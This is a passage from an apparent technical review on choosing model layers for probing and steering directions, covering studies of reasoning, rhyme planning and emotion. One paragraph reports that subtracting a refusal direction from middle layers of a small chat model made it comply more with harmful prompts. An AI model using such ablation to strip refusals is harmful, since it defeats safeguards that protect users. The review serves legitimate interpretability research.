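A vector that only promotes "Wait" could also score well in the middle layers, because the score measures the effect on a single token at the start of the behaviour. The steering results are better evidence. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally increased the share of the text that showed the behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share. But GPT-4o also labelled these texts, and it might label a sentence as backtracking because it starts with "Wait". Features triggered by particular words have been mistaken for reasoning features in the same way. The steering test also used only the chosen layers, so it doesn't show that they work better than others.

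### Training a vector at each layer

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) compared layers more directly in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They added a vector to one layer's output at every token and trained only that vector, using reinforcement learning, to make correct solutions to mathematics problems more likely. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

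In Qwen, a vector at layer 16 of 28 raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 40.1%, compared with 43.8% from training the whole model. A vector at layer 0 raised it to 35.1%, and one at the last layer to 29.4%. Vectors at most layers therefore improve accuracy, but those in the middle layers improve it more. In Llama, a vector at layer 9 of 32 raised accuracy from 11.7% to 24.7%, and one at layer 0 raised it to 21.0%.

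Some of these gains may not come from better reasoning. The models sampled their answers from the predicted probabilities, which lowers accuracy. Without any vector, Qwen scored 24.8% and Llama 21.5% when they always chose the most likely token. A vector that only made the predictions more certain could therefore produce much of the improvement, particularly in Llama.

A vector can also do badly at a layer for a mechanical reason. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen reached only about 21%, far below those at neighbouring layers, and Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. A vector at layer 0 can succeed because of how the 27 later layers respond to it, so its success is not evidence that layer 0 contains a direction for reasoning.

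The last-layer vector is the easiest to understand because no layer comes after it, so it can only change the logits of tokens. In Qwen, it mainly promotes "To", almost entirely as the first word of the answer. A fixed vector can have such a specific effect because the softmax makes the change in a token's probability depend on how likely the token already was. Adding 2 to the logit of "To" raises its probability from 20% to 65% in one context, but only from 0.01% to 0.07% in another.

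Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The same effect was weaker in Llama, where the word was "Step". So even a vector trained only to produce correct answers can be tied to a specific output token.

The vector at the second-to-last layer can act through only one more layer. Sinii and colleagues tested which part of that layer matters by inserting the vector after the attention part instead of before it. The vector kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama, so it works largely through the MLP and by affecting the output directly. In Qwen, it promotes words about the process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", as well as line breaks and the markers that start comments in Python code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the process words may keep the model from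 ending its answer too early.

The middle-layer vectors often give large gains, but their effects pass through many later components, and Sinii and colleagues leave the mechanism as an open problem.

### Moving a direction from one layer to another

Vectors at different layers could give similar gains because they all do the same thing. A push at layer 5 might travel through the model and arrive at layer 20 as the vector that training finds there. To test this, Sinii and colleagues measured how a vector $s_i$, added at layer $i$, changes the state at a later layer $\ell$:

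$$\Delta_{i \to \ell}(x) = h_\ell(x;\, s_i) - h_\ell(x).$$

They first checked whether the shift points the same way on different tokens. One layer after the push, its average cosine similarity to the mean shift was at least 0.8. The similarity fell in later layers, though in Qwen it stayed above 0.3, and it rose again towards the end. The shift therefore comes to vary more between tokens but keeps a common direction.

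They then compared the shift with $s_\ell$, the vector trained at the later layer. The similarity fell quickly as the layers got further apart, until the two were nearly orthogonal, so steering at an early layer does not reproduce the later layer's vector.

A push can be orthogonal to the later vector even if it has turned by much less than 90 degrees. For example, a push of $(4, 0, 0)$ that arrives as $(4, 3, 0)$ has turned by only 37 degrees. If training at the later layer produces $(0, 0, 5)$, the similarity between that vector and the push that arrives is zero.

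Both changes can still improve the answers. The layers after layer 20 receive only the states at layer 20, so a push from layer 5 can improve accuracy only through the shift it causes there. In Qwen, the shifts from all layers but the last are even similar by the final state. Their average directions there had similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but only about 0.21 with the last-layer vector.

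A vector's direction matters, at least in layers 14 and 15. Sinii and colleagues trained a new vector at each of these layers that had to be orthogonal to the original, and neither performed as well as the one it replaced.

A direction extracted at one layer is therefore likely to work in the next one or two layers, but becomes less reliable with distance. Moving it to a later layer also skips the processing in between. When Sinii and colleagues added Qwen's second-to-last vector after the final layer instead of before it, much of its gain disappeared. Moving a direction to an earlier layer may be safer, because the residual stream can carry it forward to the layer it came from. This could explain why adding a layer 28 direction at earlier layers had about the same effect for Zhang and colleagues. For a distant layer, extracting the direction again is better.

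Vectors from one model sometimes also work in a related model. Sinii and colleagues added vectors from all layers of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the instruction-tuned version, which gained 74% as much as it did from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did with no vectors.

### Steering with features that depend on much of the text

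If reasoning steps correspond to features that depend on a lot of context, strengthening those features might improve reasoning. Lin and colleagues tried this at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at 59% of its depth. They took the 20% of features with the highest nonlocality and amplified all of them slightly whenever they were active. For comparison, they did the same with the lowest 20% and with a random 20%. They also amplified a single feature that an earlier study had chosen because it fires on words typical of reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the results were:

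| Features amplified | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | – |
| Highest nonlocality | 91.1% | 4.6 |
| Lowest nonlocality | 90.3% | 3.8 |
| Random | 90.1% | 3.6 |
| One feature for reasoning words | 90.4% | 3.9 |

Amplifying random features gave more than three quarters of the largest gain, so most of the improvement does not depend on nonlocality. Amplifying high-nonlocality features improved results by about 1 point more than amplifying random ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 2.1. When the model answered each problem four times and only its most common answer was scored, the difference shrank to 0.2 points.

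Random features may help because the unsteered model sometimes produces degenerate text, and almost any small disturbance might prevent this. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B don't have this problem, and no group of features clearly improved on their unsteered performance.

The test also provides little evidence about depth. In the same model, the high group was 1.1 points above the low group at layer 10, 0.9 below it at layer 11 and 1.3 above it at layer 12. The groups differed most in how much they could reduce accuracy. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, fivefold amplification of the 5% of features with the lowest nonlocality cut accuracy on another benchmark from 44% to 8%, while amplifying the highest 5% cut it only to 41%. Lin and colleagues call the steering experiment a proof of concept and don't expect nonlocality to predict which features are useful for steering.

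### Dictionaries trained on whole steps

An ordinary SAE describes one token at a time, so a reasoning step of 30 tokens gets 30 descriptions. Averaging the model's states over each sentence and training the SAE on the averages can give a single description instead. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) does this with 430,122 sentences of reasoning, at six evenly spaced layers of each model. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) also uses SAEs to find reasoning behaviours without labels, and treats each decoder direction as a possible "reasoning vector".

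Averaging over the tokens in a step uses the model's own states, so it could show how step-level features change with depth. However, it weakens any signal that appears on only one or two tokens, which may include the signal that the model is changing its approach.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model as an encoder and a second model as a decoder. The encoder reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and its final state passes through a sparse layer. The decoder must write out the current step from the sparse features and the earlier text.

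The decoder already has the earlier text, so the features need to describe only what is new. Suppose the earlier text includes the fact that 12 eggs cost $4, and the next step is to work out that 36 eggs cost $12. The features need to store only something like "scale up to 36", because the price of 12 eggs is already in the text.

These features predicted some properties of a step much better than the features of token-level SAEs did, with the largest advantage for the step's length and first word. On a set of school mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues used them to predict whether a step was correct with 79 to 81% accuracy, compared with 72 to 74% for token-level features. On MATH-500, though, the token-level features did slightly better, at about 87% against 83 to 86%.

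That advantage is less surprising given that the encoder processes the whole step and the decoder has to reproduce it. Features computed from a finished step can't show that language models have some information about whether a step is correct before they write it, which is what Yang and colleagues suggest.

The method also doesn't show at what depth step-level features appear. The encoder starts as a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, and training changes it. Its features describe the encoder's final state and don't belong to any layer of the original model. To find the depth of step-level features, one could keep the original model fixed and train a separate step-level dictionary on each layer's states.

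### How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

The clearest example of a plan-level direction comes from a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether it had chosen "rabbit" before starting the second line or only at the end.

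The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder and the tracing method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. The method holds the attention patterns fixed so that it can calculate each feature's direct contribution to later features and to the output. Tracing back from "rabbit", they found an important group of features on the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit".

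To test this, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word of the line only when they did it at the newline token. Across 25 poems, adding a feature for a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

The plan also affected the words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison with "like". They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder misses some of them.

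The plan's position in the text is clearer than its depth in the model. The features for sounds feed the features for candidate words, so the word features must be in later layers. But a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, so changing that feature doesn't isolate the effect of a single layer.

The "green" feature also fires on the word "green" in ordinary text, even when it is misspelled. If we classified the feature by the tokens it fires on, we would call it token-bound. It acts as part of a plan because it is also active at a line break, several words before "green" appears. A plan-level direction therefore doesn't have to be one of the model's more abstract features, and measuring how abstract features are at each depth may be a poor way to find it.

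### Planning in smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found similar features in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model continues with "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Features for "accountant" are already active on "is". Deleting such features made the models less likely to write "an" in cases where they had correctly chosen it. Amplifying the features fivefold made models that had wrongly chosen "a" more likely to write "an".

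These effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed. This suggests that features for the planned word act largely through later features, such as ones that promote "an", which requires some layers after them. The logit lens would not show most of this influence.

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish *forward planning*, in which a representation makes the model write a later word, from *backward planning*, in which it also makes the model write words that lead up to that word. In couplets, they found forward planning but little backward planning. Changing the sound features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words before the rhyme didn't lead up to it any better.

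Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the final word. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have led towards it. Both findings could be right if models prepare for a rhyme only a few words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that do this, such as one that promotes "night" just before the model writes "in the night".

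Maar and colleagues also steered the rhyme by adding a difference-of-means vector at a single token. For each model, they used the layer and token position that worked best, and the position was either the last word of the first line or the newline. Steering at the last word is harder to interpret. If the first line ends in "fright", changing the state at "fright" changes the word that the model has to rhyme with, so steering there would work even if the model chose a rhyme only at the end of the second line.

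### Different depths at different tokens

Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) tested both positions at every layer in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". While the model continued from one line, they replaced its state at one layer and position with the state from the other line. They counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the other first line.

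In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, replacing the state at the last word changed the rhyme, but replacing it at the newline did not. Around layer 30, the effect moved from the word to the newline. The effect at the newline peaked at layer 33, or 53% of the model's depth, where the replacement changed the rhyme 63% of the time. With only five pairs of lines, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48 to 78%.

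Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, several of which attend from the newline almost entirely to the last word. They ran the model with only the last word's state replaced, recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted only those outputs into a normal run. This changed the rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing the whole state. Replacing MLP outputs at the newline had no effect. The plan therefore appears at the newline halfway through the model because that is where these heads copy the rhyme. The depth at which it appears may have little to do with how abstract the features there are.

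Only Gemma used the newline state to choose the rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last word kept its influence throughout the model, and replacing the newline state had almost no effect at any layer. A linear probe could still predict the rhyme from the newline state in these two models, so the probe's success doesn't show that a model uses that state to choose the rhyme.

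## How should one choose the layer in which to look for a direction?

The best layer depends on whether we want to detect a property or change the model's behaviour. In the rhyme experiments, a probe could read the rhyme at a token that two of the three models didn't use to choose the rhyme. Similarly, a layer can contain a readable direction that has no effect when we add it to the model's activations. Many people use the middle layer, which works for some behaviours, but it is safer to test every layer and confirm the chosen one on new data.

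### When the middle layer fails

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes a cheap way to predict where steering will work. It uses prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and applies the logit lens at each layer. The *linear accessibility* of a layer is the share of prompts for which the correct answer comes out on top:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{\text{number of prompts whose top token at layer } \ell \text{ is correct}}{\text{number of prompts}}.$$

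If the lens gives the right answer at layer 20 for 30 of 150 prompts, the score there is 0.2.

Billa used five kinds of prompt, including sums, opposites and the days of the week. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero up to layer 15 for all five and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The effect of steering with a difference of means followed a similar curve, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across layers. Part of this agreement arises because the score and the steering effect both rise with depth, and the correlation was 0.51 after controlling for depth.

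A second experiment tested the middle-layer rule directly by steering prompts about London towards "Paris". At layer 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of 16 in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, the score was zero and the steered text was identical to the original. When steered at layer 22, Gemma continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering OLMo at layer 13 gave similar results.

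These successes came late in the model partly because the experiment measured how much steering raised the probability of one token, which is what late directions do best. On the five kinds of prompt in Gemma, always steering at the second-to-last layer worked almost as well as choosing the layer by its score. For geography, the highest score was in the last layer, where steering did almost nothing, so the method has to exclude that layer.

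Linear accessibility may be more useful for predicting whether steering can work at all. In five models, the correlation between a pair's highest linear accessibility score and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". But many pairs had both a score and an effect near zero, and among Gemma's pairs with a score above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.52.

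The score also doesn't suit reasoning steps such as backtracking, which has no single correct first token. We could compute the score for "Wait", but we would then find a layer where it is easy to promote that word.

Billa took 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and measured how well a refusal direction separated them at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In layers 0 to 2, the direction classified 65 to 88% of prompts correctly, but subtracting it did not make the model more likely to comply. At the middle layer, it classified 98.8% correctly, and from that layer on, subtracting it did make the model more likely to comply.

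Separability and steering effect correlated at 0.945, but Billa tested steering at only eight layers. Steering failed at the four early layers and worked at the four later ones, so almost any quantity that rises with depth would correlate well with that pattern.

### The best layer can differ between prompts

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) construct a tiny model in which no single layer is best for every input. Its state has two numbers, $(a, b)$. Layer 1 holds the token's embedding, and layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero. The score for the target behaviour simplifies to $2a - 1 - c(b)$, where $c(b)$ is 0 when $b$ is 0, 3 when $b$ is between 4 and 12, 0 when $b$ is 16, and −3 when $b$ is 20.

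The steering vectors are ordinary differences of means, $(1, -6)$ at layer 1 and $(1, 4)$ at layer 2. Here is what they do to two tokens that both start with a score of −1:

| Embedding | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −8) | (1, −14) becomes (1, 0), score 1 | (0, 0) becomes (1, 4), score −2 |
| (0, 16) | (1, 10), score −2 | (1, 20), score 4 |

For the first token, the layer 1 vector pushes $b$ further below zero, and layer 2 then erases it. For the second, the same vector moves $b$ into a range that worsens the score. In this example, steering at the wrong layer is worse than not steering at all. The score must be nonlinear in the logits, since otherwise layer 2 would always be best. The example proves that the best layer can vary, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

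Gadgil and colleagues tested how much the best layer varies in practice by steering two chat models on multiple-choice questions about 13 behaviours. They measured *steerability*, how fast the log-odds of the desired answer rise with steering strength. They also trained a small network to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
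| Steerability, one layer per behaviour | 1.26 | 1.49 |
| Steerability, predicted layer for each prompt | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| Gain from the predicted layer | 19% | 12% |
| Gain from the best layer in hindsight | 55% | 86% |
| Average distance of the best layer from the fixed one | 3.8 layers | 6.5 layers |

The gains from choosing the layer in hindsight are an upper bound, because reaching them means trying every layer on the prompt in question. The gains of 12 and 19% are more realistic because they are for new prompts. Adapting the vector to each prompt while keeping the layer fixed helped more, with a steerability of 2.10 in Llama and 1.89 in Qwen.

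An average can also hide failures. With a fixed layer and vector, about a quarter of the prompts in Llama did not move in the intended direction.

### Where correct answers are easiest to recognise

If we only want to read a property, *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking somewhat past the middle layer. The researchers gave five models questions, each followed by a possible answer, and recorded the state at the last token. They computed a direction by averaging the difference between the states for correct and wrong answers over 50 questions. For a new question, they chose the answer whose state lay furthest along this direction.

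Armstrong and colleagues conclude that correctness is generally easiest to read about 65 to 70% of the way through a model. On science questions, the best depth was 65% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B and 70% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but 60% in Llama-3.2-1B.

However, the study tested only depths from 60 to 90%, so it can't show that the middle layer, at 50%, is worse. The best layer for Llama-3.2-1B was the shallowest one tested, so an earlier layer might have been better still.

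Some of the peaks are also weak. Gemma's accuracy was 65.0% at 60% depth, 67.8% at 75% and 65.6% at 80%. With 500 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about two points. Qwen-2.5-7B had a clearer peak, with 82.5% at its best depth and 75.2% at the depths on either side.

In a fuller sweep, Llama-3.2-1B scored 53.2% at 75% depth and only 44.2% at 60%. But unless many answers were tied, the figures for 75% depth can't be right. They imply that the correct answer lay furthest along the direction for 53.2% of questions and least far along it for 54.0%, which adds up to more than 100%.

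The directions were also specific to the kind of question. In most of the models, the direction for science questions was nearly at right angles to the one for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A direction for correct reasoning steps in algebra may therefore not work for geometry, and the best layer for geometry may differ too.

### Why reading and steering can have different best layers

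Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared reading and steering in three models that process text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions and used steering vectors to make the models' writing more joyful, angry or sad. The best layers, counted from zero, were:

| Model | Number of layers | Best for reading | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
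| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Steering Qwen with the joy vector at the layer where joy was easiest to read had no more effect than steering with a random vector. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold advantage for steering elsewhere, but they compare steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering at layer 18 alone was about seven times as effective as at layer 27, but the confidence intervals overlap. A sweep of all 28 layers with more text supports the same conclusion, since the effects peaked at layers 17 to 20 and were close to zero in the earliest and latest layers. The result for MiniCPM is less certain because steering four of its layers together had no clear effect on joy.

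A late layer can be good for reading and bad for steering because few layers remain to act on the change. In Qwen, the logit lens typically placed the emotion word among the top 50 tokens from layer 23 on, shortly after the best layers for steering. Late layers worked best in the London experiment, however, probably because writing "Paris" requires one token, while a joyful tone affects many word choices.

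Steering can also fail because the model has already copied the information to another token. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, which answers questions about images. Probes could detect what an image showed from the image tokens throughout the model, but steering those tokens worked best in early layers. After layer 12, replacing the image tokens with zeros barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, most likely because the text tokens already held the relevant information.

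Probe accuracy can't help us choose a layer if it is perfect at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports 100% probe accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5.

The direction matters as well as the layer. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it receives conflicting instructions. At layer 12, steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the rate of successful control only from 0.132 to 0.156. At the same layer, steering along the average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530.

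Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push into three factors. Let $v$ be the direction and $J$ the matrix that converts a small change in the state into a change in the logits. Let $r$ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is then approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv),$$

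where $\sigma_p$ and $\text{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities.

The first factor, *capacity*, measures how much the push changes the output. The second, *responsiveness*, equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability of the concept's tokens before the push. It is close to zero when those tokens are very unlikely, which is why the last-layer vector of Sinii and colleagues promoted "To" almost only at the start of an answer. The third, *alignment*, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

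In tests on four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the concept less likely. An ordinary probe is trained only to separate examples, so it may not account for any of these three properties. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with high capacity, steering improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

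Even a direction that correctly represents a plan may have little effect on the next token. To detect a delayed effect as well, one can apply the formula to each later token and add up the results.

### A worked search for a backtracking direction

Suppose we want a direction for backtracking in a 26-layer model that writes out its reasoning. The numbers in this example are invented. We collect the model's solutions to 600 problems, mark places where it abandons an approach, and choose an equal number of places where it carries on. We use the state just before each place, so that the first word of the new step can't affect it.

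We then split the problems into three sets of 200. We use the first to build directions and the second to compare layers, and leave the third unused until the end. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) similarly fits a direction for correctness on 200 questions and tests its steering effect on 617 others.

At every layer, we compute a difference of means on the first set of examples and measure its AUROC on the second. This rules out directions that only fit the examples used to build them.

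As a baseline for each layer, we train a classifier on the last few words before each position in the text, without the model's states. If the baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.79, a classifier that reaches 0.81 from a layer's states may be detecting little more than words.

We paraphrase the earlier text but keep the reason for backtracking, which rules out a direction tied to one phrasing. We also insert words such as "wait" and "but" into solutions that are going well, as Ma and colleagues did with ordinary web text. This catches directions that only detect these words, which can pass the paraphrase test if the paraphrases keep them.

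To compare layers, we scale each layer's own direction to the same fraction of the hidden state's length, add it at that layer during ordinary solutions, and count how often the model changes its approach. We also add random directions of the same length to check whether the layer is sensitive to any disturbance. We then forbid "Wait" and similar openings, which rules out a direction that works only by promoting those words.

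Four of the 26 layers might give these results, with the last three columns in percentage points:

| Layer | AUROC | AUROC on paraphrases | Extra backtracking | Extra with "Wait" forbidden | Extra from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 24 | 21 | 2 |
| 24 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 19 | 3 | 1 |

Layer 2 mostly detects words. Layer 11 is the best choice for a monitor, and layer 15 is the best for steering. Layer 24 also detects the situation, but its direction acts mainly by making the model write "Wait". For layer 15, we should count the problems on which steering reduced backtracking, since the average could hide them.

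**One should confirm the choice on new data**, because picking the best of 26 layers partly selects for luck. If no layer held any information and we tested each on 200 balanced examples, their accuracies would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the layers were also independent, the best one would score about 57% on average, and the chance that at least one passed a 5% significance test would be $1 - 0.95^{26}$, or 74%.

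Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the real inflation is smaller. But it grows if we also try several steering strengths, token positions and ways of computing the direction. We therefore fix these choices and run the tests once on the third set. If the effect at layer 15 falls from 24 points to 17 on that set, we report 17.

To find out whether the backtracking direction at layer 20 continues the one at layer 15, we steer at layer 15 and measure how the state changes in later layers, because cosine similarity alone is not enough to tell.

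The effect of steering a single layer may fade. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracked this effect with probes on later layers and found that it disappeared within a few layers, whereas the effect of steering a range of layers lasted to the output. Fading would explain why a direction can be easy to read but not change behaviour.

If the change reaches layer 20, we remove only the part of it that lies along the layer 20 direction and let the model continue. As a control, we remove an equally large part of the change along other directions. If the first removal cuts the extra backtracking from 17 points to 4 and the control leaves it near 17, most of the effect passes through the layer 20 direction. If both leave it near 17, the steering works mainly through something else, even if the two directions look similar.
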